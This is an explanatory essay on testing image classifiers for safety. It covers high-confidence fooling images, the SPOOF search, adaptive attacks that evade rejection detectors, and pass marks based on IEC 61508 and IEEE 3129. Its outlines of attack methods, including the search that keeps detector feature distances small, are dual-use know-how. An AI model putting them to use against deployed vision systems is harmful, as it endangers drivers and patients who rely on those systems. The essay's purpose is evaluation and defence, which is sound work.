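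*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed these data and found the agreement weak. Zhou and Firestone had counted anyone who matched the machine on two or more of the 48 images as agreeing with it, along with half of those who matched on exactly one. By that method, about 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing. On average, people matched the machine on about 10% of images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half the images or more.

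The agreement also depended on a few images. One pattern that AlexNet labelled as a chain-link fence did look like one, while 21 of the 48 patterns produced agreement at or below chance. In a new experiment with ten of the patterns and four labels for each, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random. Dujmović and colleagues then chose wrong labels that fitted the picture's obvious features, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano. Agreement dropped to 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team also generated their own images resembling static to fool AlexNet and a newer network, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

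The second set of findings is encouraging for a safety test because it shows that a laboratory can make patterns that people cannot read. But the laboratory must check each pattern, since the same search also produces recognisable images, such as chain-link fences. Zhou and Firestone say they could not tell in advance which images people would decipher, and they recommend human testing as part of validating new models.

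Their results also suggest a defence of the classifier's choice of label, though not of its confidence. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is a dog, but a classifier can only pick the label that fits best, and a golden blob does look more like a bagel than like a baseball. A braking system has to detect whether a pedestrian is there, and a score that only means "more like a pedestrian than like anything else on the list" is not enough to establish that.

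A laboratory should therefore let viewers answer "nothing" or "cannot tell", options that most of these experiments did not offer. It also needs enough viewers. If one person in five would name the object the product reports, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that nobody on a panel of five will name it, and about a 1% chance with a panel of 20. For medical products the viewers would have to be specialists, because most people would not recognise a tumour even in a real scan.

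### Why confidence can rise without evidence

Hein and colleagues proved that the design of networks built with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leads to high-confidence predictions on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many of the standard image classifiers are ReLU networks.

A ReLU network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Inside each region every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Now take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a factor α. As α grows, the scaled image moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line cannot leave one of these regions and come back, because the regions are convex, and there are only finitely many of them. Beyond some value of α, the image therefore stays in one region for good, and the score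 of class k is

zₖ(αx) = α · bₖ + aₖ

where bₖ is the weighted sum for the original image and aₖ is the constant. The class with the largest b pulls away from the others at a steady rate, and softmax turns a growing gap between scores into a confidence that approaches 1. The result holds for almost every starting image, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the final region.

Suppose a sign reader has two classes, and in this final region the score for "stop" is 0.3α while the score for "give way" is 0.1α + 1. The gap between them is 0.2α − 1, so the confidence in "stop" is 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 0.2α)). At α = 1 that confidence is 0.31, so the classifier outputs "give way". The confidence in "stop" rises to 0.73 at α = 10, 0.95 at α = 20 and 0.9999 at α = 50, even though the scaling adds no information about the sign.

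Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so no camera can deliver an image 50 times as bright as white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. To test how much this matters, they scaled up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then cut every pixel back to the permitted range. On a network trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes of small photographs, the typical scaling factor was 8.1, which leaves about seven in eight pixel values at full brightness. The network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of these nearly white images. The theorem also does not cover vision transformers, a newer design with different components, so whether they fail has to be tested experimentally.

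### Building the test

A laboratory could turn the argument into a procedure with four steps. The numbers here are only illustrations.

1. Run a fixed search against the product, for example 50,000 queries for each class, starting from blank images, static and CPPN patterns.
2. Mix the resulting patterns with ordinary pictures and show them to 20 people. Discard any pattern in which someone names the object that the product reports.
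3. Using fresh ordinary pictures, set the confidence threshold at the level where the product accepts 95% of them.
4. Count the patterns that the product accepts at this threshold, and fail the product if their share exceeds the pass mark.

The third step stops a maker from passing by refusing almost everything. This matters for a network such as AlexNet, whose median confidence was 86.7% on real photographs it classified correctly and 88.11% on the CPPN patterns. A threshold of 86.7% would have rejected half of its correct answers and still accepted at least half of the patterns.

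An invented scan reader shows the trade-off in more detail. The laboratory has 1,000 usable scans and 200 patterns that passed the human check:

| Threshold | Usable scans rejected | Patterns accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 (2%) | 120 (60%) |
| 0.80 | 50 (5%) | 70 (35%) |
| 0.95 | 160 (16%) | 24 (12%) |
| 0.99 | 340 (34%) | 8 (4%) |

If the product may accept at most 5% of patterns, it can pass only at the strictest threshold, which rejects a third of the usable scans. In an eye clinic, each rejected photograph can lead to a retake or a referral. Under the 95% condition, the laboratory must use the threshold of 0.80, where the product accepts 35% of the patterns and fails.

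Researchers call the figure from the fourth step the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. They often also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random ordinary picture gets a higher confidence than a random pattern. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but a product on sale runs at one threshold, so the false positive rate suits a pass-fail test better.

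Hein and colleagues showed how much the choice of patterns affects the result. They trained one CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way, a second to give low confidence on noise images, and a third to give low confidence even on the highest-confidence image that an attack could find near each noise image. The table gives the share of images each network accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary test pictures. "Searched noise" is noise that an attack has adjusted to raise confidence, and the last column covers photographs of objects outside the ten classes.

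| Training | Plain noise | Searched noise | Photographs of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8% | 100% | 71.5% |
| With noise | 0% | 98.3% | 72.0% |
| With searched noise | 0% | 0.8% | 71.1% |

The second network would pass a test made of stored noise images but fail almost completely once the tester searched for images it gets wrong. The third would pass both tests without losing any accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the requirement can be met. However, its makers tested it with a stronger version of the attack they had used in training, and a different kind of search might have found more failures.

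The last column is more troubling for supporters of the test, because it shows that a network that rejects almost every meaningless pattern can still accept 71% of photographs of things it has never learned. Those photographs are much closer to what a car will meet. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous, so they want to judge safety monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch. A confident label on an empty pattern is always a wrong prediction, but these figures suggest that eliminating such errors may do little to reduce other kinds.

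### Current classifiers still fail

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the original experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. All three classified meaningless patterns with high confidence, and ViT-B/16 was generally the easiest to fool. The newest of the three, ViT-B/16, dates from 2020, but designs like these are still common components of vision systems.

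They also introduced a simpler attack, SPOOF, which starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen pixel value at a time and keeps each change that raises confidence in the target class. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 96.85% for AlexNet, 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 99.61% for ViT-B/16. The images were still almost entirely black, with less than 4% of pixels changed. A run covering all 1,000 classes took between 12 minutes and 1.7 hours on Nvidia H200 processors, so computing time would not stop a laboratory from running a fresh search on every product.

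A standard would have to fix the number of queries, because the length of the search greatly affects the result. When Gupta, Adami and Dolson evolved static against AlexNet with about 8,000 queries per class, as in the original work, they got a median confidence of 25.89%. With 50,000 queries it was 99.91%. AlexNet therefore seemed resistant to static in 2014 mostly because the search had stopped early.

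Retraining with an extra fooling class gave little protection. With three times as many queries, SPOOF again reached median confidences above 97% on all three retrained networks. Retraining clearly helped only ResNet-50 against evolved static, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. But Gupta, Adami and Dolson retrained only the last layer of each network, a weak form of the remedy, and the better ImageNet result from 2014 came from training a whole new network.

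A similar weakness affects systems that do not produce class confidences. Encoders such as CLIP turn pictures and text into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are, and other software uses these similarity scores to search for images. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) changed less than 1% of the values in white images to make them match chosen descriptions. CLIP ranked the intended ImageNet class above the 999 others in 94.1% of cases. On average, the altered images also had higher similarity scores than real photographs of the class.

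The same study tested BiomedCLIP, an encoder for medical images. It scored nearly blank images with no visible anatomy as more similar to radiology reports than the real X-rays the reports described, with an average of 0.51 against 0.41. In one test, such an image displaced the true X-rays from the search results, and the model meant to check them could not complete its task. The images were specific to one encoder and sensitive to changes such as resizing, so they would be hard to use through a camera, but they are still a reason not to rely on the similarity score.

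### Models that can decline to answer

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are not tied to a fixed list of classes and could reply that a picture shows nothing, but they often don't. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions with either a black image or a real image that was not the one the question was about. The models treated the wrong or missing image as the right one in 45% to 88% of replies, depending on the model. Some of the questions were about chest X-rays and pathology slides. These were mid-sized open models such as Gemma-3-12B, and the leading commercial models may do better.

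Ahmed and colleagues attribute the problem to standard training data, which contain no missing or mismatched images, so models are never rewarded for declining to answer. When they added such images with refusals as the correct answers, the share of unsupported replies fell to between 3% and 18%. However, one model, trained four times from different random starts, wrongly declined 3.5% to 25% of valid images. A regulator would need to see both error rates, as with the scan reader's threshold.

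A model that refuses to name one kind of unrecognisable image may still name another. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave models the option to answer "unknown". One large model, Qwen3-32B, chose it for 81% of heavily noisy images but only 5% of heavily blacked-out ones, and two smaller models never chose it for either. A test that used only noisy images would have made Qwen3-32B look much safer than it was.

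There is some evidence that models already contain the information they need to refuse. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) used pairs of physics videos in which one small change made the outcome impossible to determine. All 16 models tested were poor at declining to answer in those cases. Yet in the open models examined, a simple classifier could often detect from internal activity whether the question had an answer, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. This supports the view that a product's scores and answers are a poor guide to its own uncertainty, and that makers could do something about it.

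### Attacks on rejection methods

Makers can add a separate detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs, so a serious test has to attack the detector too. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual adversarial attack. Its method starts with a photograph that the network classifies correctly and changes it by at least a set amount, while keeping the network's confidence in the original label close to 100%. In a pilot, five people answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time for the most heavily changed pictures. That figure comes from only 12 judgements, although a separate network and CLIP also had trouble recognising the pictures.

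A label that is still correct does not show that the network used what remained of the photograph, because every step of the search adjusts the picture to favour that label.

Borji tested three rejection methods on CIFAR-10, each with its threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures. A confidence threshold and an energy score, which uses the class scores before softmax, caught none of the altered images. A Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far the network's internal features lie from those of normal images, caught all of them. Borji then changed the search so that it also kept this feature distance small. Detection dropped to 0%, while at least 99% of the images kept their label and remained just as far from the originals. The same images evaded a second detector fitted to different data, so an attacker would need to know only what type of detector the product used.

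These results mean that the test must use an adaptive search, so the laboratory has to know how the product rejects images. The laboratory also has to set the threshold on pictures that the maker did not use to fit the detector. One detector in Borji's study seemed to resist the adaptive attack, but only because its threshold was set on its own training data, and it rejected 77% of ordinary images that were not in that data.

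Borji's results also give supporters their best argument for a separate test. A network trained to resist small adversarial changes kept 45% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for an undefended one, but the new search still succeeded against it every time. Across the defended networks, the two kinds of resistance were almost uncorrelated. The comparison covers only a few defences on small images, but it suggests that a product could pass a test on adversarial images and still have this weakness.

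The larger difficulty is that a strict test might fail almost every product. SPOOF found patterns that fooled the three standard networks for 89% to 100% of classes, and a test that every product fails cannot separate careful makers from careless ones. A narrower rule would avoid this by covering only makers who rely on confidence scores as a safeguard. A carmaker whose classifier failed could still sell the car if it showed that another safeguard, such as a radar check, did not depend on the camera's scores. A scan reader that sends only its low-confidence cases to a radiologist would have to pass the test.

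## The case for a pass mark based on adversarial failure rates

A test on unrecognisable images can show that a product's confidence scores are unreliable, but not how often the product will fail. Safety engineers usually start by deciding how many dangerous failures per hour, or per use, people can tolerate, and then look for evidence that a system stays below that limit. When lives depend on the system, the limit can be one dangerous failure in ten million hours, and no affordable set of ordinary photographs can confirm a rate that low.

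Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, propose a shortcut in which a tester attacks the classifier, treats its failure rate under attack as an upper bound on its failure rate in bad real conditions, and rejects the classifier if that bound is above the limit.

### How many images a low failure rate needs

Suppose a classifier gets each image wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets n images in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n images without a failure, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

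(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a classifier makes no errors on 10,000 images, the size of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than 3 times in 10,000. To lower that bound to one in ten million, the tester needs 30 million images with no errors. A single error raises the requirement to about 47 million.

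If a person takes ten seconds to check each label, 30 million images take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. The labels also have to be almost perfect, or the labellers' mistakes would outnumber the errors they are looking for. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 30 million frames in under 12 days, but video helps little because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and the rule requires independent trials.

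The same arithmetic works for hours of operation, as Ladkin (2015) shows in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. Establishing a bound of one failure in ten million hours takes 30 million hours without a failure, or 3,000 hours for each car in a fleet of 10,000.

Ladkin also insists that the test inputs must follow the same distribution as the inputs in later use. One example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old records but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will keep failing there, even though the two sets of inputs match at every other point. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats changed software as a new item, so retraining a network also resets the count to zero.

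### The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508

The limits come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) describes how engineers identify the events that could hurt someone, judge how far the risk of each must fall, and add safety functions to reduce it. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level has a range of tolerable failure rates.

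| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

The low-demand column is far easier to meet, requiring only 3,000 demands without a failure for SIL 3, but it covers only functions used no more than once a year. Abrahamsen (2010) gives car brakes as an example of high demand. Emergency braking that depends on a camera constantly monitoring the road would presumably belong in the hourly column too, as would a scan reader in daily use.

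These figures apply to whole safety functions, and, as Ladkin notes, the standard sets no numerical target for software. It classes software failures as systematic, meaning that a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that a program can still have a failure rate, because its inputs arrive more or less at random. It therefore rejects some engineers' conclusion that statistics don't apply to software failures.

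A third edition of IEC 61508 is in preparation, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-5 ED3* lists the vote on one of its parts as closed on 13 November 2026. The draft of Part 1 from BSI, the British standards body, divides AI software into three classes. It covers the first class on its own and the second only in combination with a further technical specification. Its integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs any of the three, but they may not apply directly to every image classifier, even under the new edition.

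### Attacks as a substitute for millions of images

Meyers and colleagues note that dust, lens flare, low light, rain and failing sensors all alter the image that reaches the classifier, and that any of these alterations might happen to fool it. An attack searches for the most harmful alteration, so a classifier should do no worse in everyday bad conditions than it does under attack.

Their procedure measures failure rates on clean and attacked images, using several kinds of attack. It then repeats the measurements over a range of settings, to see how much the result varies, and rejects any model that does not consistently meet the integrity levels. A developer could run it after every software change, with no car or MRI scanner involved. The central quantity is

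λ = wrong classifications / total time in seconds

Two further formulas compare a defended model with the original, or "control":

change in accuracy (%) = 100 × (accuracy − control accuracy) / control accuracy

relative change in failure rate = (λ of control − λ) / λ

In both, a positive number means an improvement.

The experiments used two network designs from Mądry and colleagues: a small one for MNIST's handwritten digits and a larger one, a ResNet, for CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Meyers and colleagues trained versions with different defences, tested each on 10,000 clean images, and attacked each in eight ways on the same 100 images.

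| Attack | What it does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | Takes one step that raises the loss | Gradients |
| Projected gradient descent | Takes repeated steps, staying within ε | Gradients |
| Carlini–Wagner | Seeks a small change that gives a confident wrong answer | Gradients |
| DeepFool | Estimates the nearest boundary between classes and crosses it | Scores and gradients |
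| Few-pixel | Changes 1 to 16 pixels by any amount | Scores |
| Threshold | Changes many pixels slightly, by trial and error | Scores |
| Adversarial patch | Puts one pattern on every image, covering 3% to 100% of it | Scores |
| HopSkipJump | Feels its way along the boundary between classes | Labels only |

Some defences changed the training images, for example by adding noise or storing the pixels less precisely. Others blurred or rounded the output confidences, or withheld answers with confidence below 50%. The team tried hundreds of combinations of attack and defence.

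Every defence lowered accuracy on clean images, and none helped against every attack. DeepFool changed the answer on 80% of images, and patches could fool the networks on nearly all images. HopSkipJump, which uses only the final label, sometimes needed only ten queries. Attacks took about half a second per image on average.

Withholding low-confidence answers gave the best accuracy, but partly because the team left the withheld images out of the calculation. In a car, any object the software does not identify should be counted as missed.

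Meyers and colleagues estimated the failure rate under attack at roughly 0.1 per second on MNIST and 100 per second on CIFAR-10. Their limit for SIL 3 in continuous use is 10⁻¹¹ per second, close to the standard's 10⁻⁷ per hour. The two rates exceed that limit by factors of about ten billion and ten trillion, and they concluded that every configuration fell far short of any reasonable definition of "safety-critical".

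The networks would have failed even without an attack. Their reported accuracy on clean images was 99.96% for MNIST and 99.83% for CIFAR-10, or 4 and 17 errors per 10,000 images. Even the lower error rate is thousands of times higher than one in ten million. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that both measures miss the standard by many orders of magnitude, so the gap between them hardly mattered for their verdict. An attack adds information about safety mainly when a product makes no mistakes on any of the clean images a laboratory has the resources to test.

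### Seconds of computing are not hours of driving

The formula for λ divides by computing time. If an attack breaks 80 of 100 images in 50 seconds, λ is 1.6 per second. On a processor ten times as fast, the same network gives the same wrong answers and λ is 16. Meyers and colleagues recognise this and conclude that faster hardware cannot solve the problem, but it also makes slower hardware appear to solve it. A defence that changes no answers but doubles the running time halves λ, which counts as a 100% improvement under the formula for relative change. In the experiments, the modest gains in failure rate came largely from longer running times.

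To compare a failure rate per image with the hourly limits in IEC 61508, a tester would need to know how many images the product processes in an hour and how it handles wrong answers. A camera at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a classifier that misreads one frame in 10,000 makes about 11 mistakes an hour. None of these mistakes is a dangerous failure if the car tracks the object across frames and brakes in time.

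Meyers and colleagues left out defences that use a second program to detect attacks, reasoning that each component must meet the standard in isolation. Technical guidance from Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial control equipment, applies the hourly limit to the entire safety-related system and adds up the rates of the components in a chain. In a chain without backup, the classifier would be allowed only part of that limit, a stricter requirement than Meyers and colleagues assume. But a detector that catches wrong answers before they cause harm should count in the product's favour.

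Sources also disagree about the unit of time. For equipment that works on demand, Meyers and colleagues list SIL ranges from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ failures per second, but the standard gives those figures per hour. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that builds on the 2023 study, gives the same ranges per year. A year is about 32 million times as long as a second. Networks that missed the limit by a factor of ten billion would fail whichever unit was used, but a much better product could pass in one unit and fail in another.

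Supporters can reply that λ is useful for comparing two models on the same machine, and that time matters to an attacker. In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) compare the hours or days it takes to train a network with the seconds it takes to find an image that fools it. Meyers (2024) measures cost and robustness across different hardware and examines the effect of slower clock speeds separately. Such comparisons could help a developer discard a weak design early, but a pass mark would be better based on the share of images for which the attack succeeds than on the time it takes.

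### Attackable share and failure frequency

Even that share is not a failure rate in the sense of IEC 61508. It measures how many images have at least one harmful change within the limit, whereas a failure rate also depends on how often such a change occurs. If the attacks find every harmful change and real disturbances stay within the limit, then

f = a × q

where f is the frequency of wrong answers in use, a is the attackable share, and q is the chance that a real disturbance to an attackable image is one of the harmful ones.

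A sign reader that an attack fools half as often as another can still make five times as many errors under natural disturbances. In a hypothetical example, an attack breaks 80% of images for the first reader, but the chance q that a natural disturbance to one of those images causes an error is only 1 in 100,000, so the reader errs on 8 images in a million. For the second reader, the attack breaks only 40% of images, but q is 1 in 10,000, so it errs on 40 in a million. q can plausibly be small, since random noise fools classifiers far less often than tailored changes do.

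Meyers and colleagues accept that most noise is harmless, and say that the true error rate lies somewhere between the error rate on clean images and the failure rate under attack. The failure rate under attack can still serve as an upper bound, even if it is pessimistic. An engineer who cannot measure q may reasonably assume the worst and set it to 1. A low attackable share would then be strong evidence of safety, but the test might also reject safe products.

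A skilled attacker with enough access could push q close to 1, and the attackable share would then be the more relevant number. But IEC 61508 offers little support for basing a pass mark on deliberate attacks. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard asks engineers to consider malicious action in their risk analysis but otherwise leaves the subject to security standards. A pass mark that uses its integrity levels therefore has to be based on dust, glare and sensor noise, for which q matters.

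Other branches of engineering have a way to deal with this. A manufacturer can run a component hot so that it wears out in weeks, then use a known relation between temperature and wear to predict its life at normal temperature. The 2025 thesis by Meyers describes a statistical tool from this field, the accelerated failure time model:

log T = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + random error

T is the time until failure, which in the thesis is how long a model withstands an attack. Each x is a feature such as network depth or hardware type. Predicting failures on the road would also require fitting the statistical model to road failure data, the same data that the shortcut was meant to make unnecessary.

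### Disturbances that the attack leaves out

The bound does not hold if real conditions alter images in ways the attack does not cover. Suppose the test lets each pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Low sun on a dirty windscreen can shift thousands of pixels by 100 levels. A product might withstand every attack within the limit and still fail to detect a pedestrian in the glare, so its failure rate in use would exceed the supposed upper bound.

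People are not good at listing in advance everything that could disturb a system. Ladkin describes developers who had explicitly tried to avoid making their software depend on GPS signals, and who assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

Like any attack, the search can also miss harmful changes within the limit. Meyers and colleagues gave each attack only ten iterations, and they argue that a better search would strengthen their conclusion. That holds for products that failed, but a better search could overturn a pass. The measured share could be too low because the search was weak, or too high because real disturbances rarely produce the harmful changes. Without further evidence, nobody can say which error is larger, so the measured share may be above or below the true failure rate.

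The best answer is to widen the test. Meyers and colleagues already measured changes in several ways, and included few-pixel and patch attacks. A laboratory could add simulated fog, blur, glare and dead pixels, and search for the worst case of each. A pass would then cover a stated list of conditions, and the maker would have to justify that list for the places where the product will be used.

### How large a change to allow

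Widening the test by raising ε creates a different problem, because a large enough change removes the object from the picture. When pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, an attack can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign.

The same reasoning gives a more exact limit on ε. If no pixel differs by more than 2ε between two images, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. If the two images have different correct labels, whatever label a classifier gives the halfway image will count as an error for at least one of them. So ε must be less than half the distance between the closest pair of differently labelled images in the test, or even a perfect product will fail.

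In medical images, a small change in pixel values can remove the feature that the system is meant to detect. Suppose a faint tumour is 10 brightness levels lighter than the tissue around it. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 10 levels (ε = 10/255) can erase it completely. A model that then reports no tumour has described the altered image correctly, but the test counts this as an error because it still uses the original label.

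Meyers and colleagues found that 80% of images are breakable, but that figure may include changes of quite different sizes. Their patches covered up to 100% of the image, and they remark that the classifier obviously becomes mostly useless once noise has replaced every pixel. They give the general limit on changes as "1 byte", which could mean one brightness level or the full range of a pixel value, since a byte stores 256 levels. For DeepFool, they explain that ε sets how far the altered image must go beyond the boundary between classes, not how far it may move from the original.

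The choice of ε can also reverse a ranking. Product A might fail on 5% of images at 2/255 and 60% at 8/255, while product B fails on 12% and 20%. With a pass mark of 10%, only A passes at the smaller limit and neither passes at the larger. Raising the pass mark to 25% lets both pass at the smaller limit, but only B at the larger.

A regulator could make the choice of ε, the limit on how much an attack may alter an image, less arbitrary by basing it on something measurable, such as the noise of the product's own camera. It could also ask people, or radiologists for scans, to confirm that the altered images still show the same thing. Publishing results at several values of ε would reveal a product whose failure rate jumps just beyond the official limit. But an ε based on camera noise is too small to cover glare, and raising it enough to do so would let the attack erase the object. Each kind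 of disturbance therefore needs its own limit, such as a maximum fog density or patch size.

### What a pass or a fail would support

A failed test refutes a maker's claim that the classifier is robust within the limit, and it gives a regulator reason to ask what else in the product would prevent an accident. It does not prove that the product fails dangerously more than once in ten million hours. A regulator that bans every product that fails the test is therefore making a precautionary judgement, and it should weigh the accidents or missed diagnoses that those products might have prevented.

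A pass supports much less than the comparison with integrity levels suggests, because the rule of three applies to attacked images too. If the attacks break none of 100 images, the 95% upper bound on the share they could break is still 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 images with no failures, and lowering it to one in ten million would take 30 million. The same limit applies to a failure rate measured per second of attack. If there are no failures in T seconds, the 95% bound is 3/T per second, so the laboratory would need about 9,500 years of unsuccessful attacks to reach 10⁻¹¹.

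The shortcut can thus reject a product with little testing, but confirming that a product meets SIL 3 takes much more. It could help support a SIL 3 claim if separate evidence put a limit on q. Suppose 300 attacked images without a failure bound the attackable share at 1%, and field data show that natural disturbances cause errors in at most one attackable image in 100,000. Together, these results would support an error rate of about one in ten million images, within the tested conditions and to the extent that the attacks were thorough. Only a mathematical proof covering every change within the attack limit could rule out the possibility that an untried attack would succeed.

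A workable pass mark would be quite different from an integrity level. It might allow attacks to succeed on at most 5% of 3,000 images, with a separate limit for each kind of disturbance and a fixed number of queries instead of a time limit. IEC 61508 provides no basis for the 5%, so the regulator would have to justify it on other grounds, such as what the best available products achieve or how many accidents a stricter mark would prevent.

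## The case for a standard score without a fixed pass mark

A regulator could require every laboratory to measure robustness in the same way and still let the acceptable score vary by product. A car that checks its camera against radar can tolerate more misread images than a scan-reading device whose "no tumour" results nobody reviews. A single pass mark would probably be too strict for the car or too lax for the device. A shared method would let buyers and regulators compare similar products, which is hard while each maker reports results from its own test.

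The closest published standard to such a method is IEEE 3129, *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition* (2023). It covers how to alter the images, count correct answers and report the results, but sets no pass mark. Chinese technology companies and universities made up most of the working group, which also included Microsoft and one carmaker, Changan. IEEE lists the standard as active, and the working group has no current projects.

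### How an IEEE 3129 test works

The standard is for cloud services that receive customers' images over the internet and return labels or boxes. Testing is therefore black-box, although IEEE expects makers to run their own white-box tests during development. The maker or a customer can request the test, and the maker, the customer or an outside laboratory can carry it out.

1. The tester and the client agree on a plan. It names the source of the images, the disturbances and attacks, their strength (including the limit ε), and the rules for a correct answer.
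2. The tester runs the clean images through the service. IEEE recommends at least 10,000 but does not insist on that number.
3. The tester applies ordinary corruptions to the same images, one at a time. These include noise, blur, fog, snow, compression and masking, and there are also tests that redraw a photograph as a sketch or in the style of Picasso.
4. The tester attacks the same images.
5. The tester reports the results and all the settings, so that the client can repeat the test.

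The attacks are either transfer attacks, which use images made against a substitute network, or query attacks, in which the tester sends the service successive variations of an image and uses the results to guide the search. An annex lists 12 transfer attacks and 16 query attacks as examples. For query attacks, the tester must set a maximum number of queries and report the share of attacks that succeed and the average number of queries used.

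With 10,000 images, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to separate most products, but far too coarse for the failure rates in IEC 61508. Running all 16 query attacks on 10,000 images, with up to 1,000 queries per image for each attack, could take 160 million queries, or nearly 19 days at 100 images per second. The parties therefore have a legitimate reason to pick a shorter list of attacks.

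A scan reader that accepts image files would fit this procedure with few changes. A car's sign reader usually gets its pictures directly from a camera, so the maker would have to give the laboratory a way to feed it images. Even then, the score would cover only the sign reader, not the software that tracks objects and applies the brakes.

### Average and worst-case robustness

IEEE 3129 uses five metrics. Accuracy is the share of clean images that the service gets right. The other four are average and worst-case robustness, each calculated once for corruptions and once for attacks. For M images and K attacks, let rᵢⱼ be 1 if the service answers correctly on image i under attack j, and 0 if it does not. Then

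average robustness = (sum of all rᵢⱼ) / (M × K)

worst-case robustness = (sum over all images of rᵢ₁ × rᵢ₂ × … × rᵢₖ) / M

where the last factor is the result for attack K. The product for an image is 1 only if the service gets that image right under every attack, so a single success by any attack removes the image from the worst-case score.

Suppose two attacks each break 2,000 of 10,000 images. Average robustness is 80% whichever images they break, but worst-case robustness depends on how far the two sets overlap:

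| Images that both attacks break | Images that at least one breaks | Average robustness | Worst-case robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 400 | 3,600 | 80% | 64% |
| 0 | 4,000 | 80% | 60% |

The middle row shows the result expected if the attacks succeed independently of each other. An attacker who can try both methods on each image will succeed on 20% to 40% of them, and the average does not show where in that range the product lies.

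The average is also easy to inflate. If the tester adds eight attacks that never succeed, average robustness rises from 80% to 96%, while worst-case robustness stays the same. Adding an attack can only lower the worst-case score or leave it unchanged, so the worst-case score is the better basis for any threshold. But a product that faces 20 attacks will tend to score lower than an equally good one that faces five, so worst-case scores are comparable only if every laboratory uses the same list of attacks.

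Both robustness scores combine resistance to attack with ordinary accuracy. A service that gets 90% of clean images right, and still gets all of those right under attack, has the same worst-case score as one that drops from 99% to 90%. A buyer also needs the accuracy on clean images to tell the two apart.

### What counts as a correct answer

If a service returns one label, the answer is correct when it matches the label of the clean image. Many services return several labels with confidence scores. For these, IEEE lets the parties consider only the top label, accept the right label anywhere among the top few, or accept it whenever its confidence exceeds an agreed threshold.

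Take the attacked stop sign from the introduction, which the classifier read as a speed limit with a confidence of 0.867 and as a stop sign with 0.117:

| Agreed rule | Verdict on the attacked sign |
|---|---|
| The top label must be right | Wrong |
| The right label must be among the top two | Correct |
| The right label must exceed 0.5 | Wrong |
| The right label must exceed 0.1 | Correct |

A car has to act on one reading, and this car would drive past the stop sign. The top-two rule makes sense for a photo search, where the user can choose from several results.

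For object detection, the parties also agree on how closely a predicted box must fit the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the predicted box is the right size but a third of its width too far left, the value is 0.5. Whether that is good enough depends on the object, since a small sideways error can put a pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the road.

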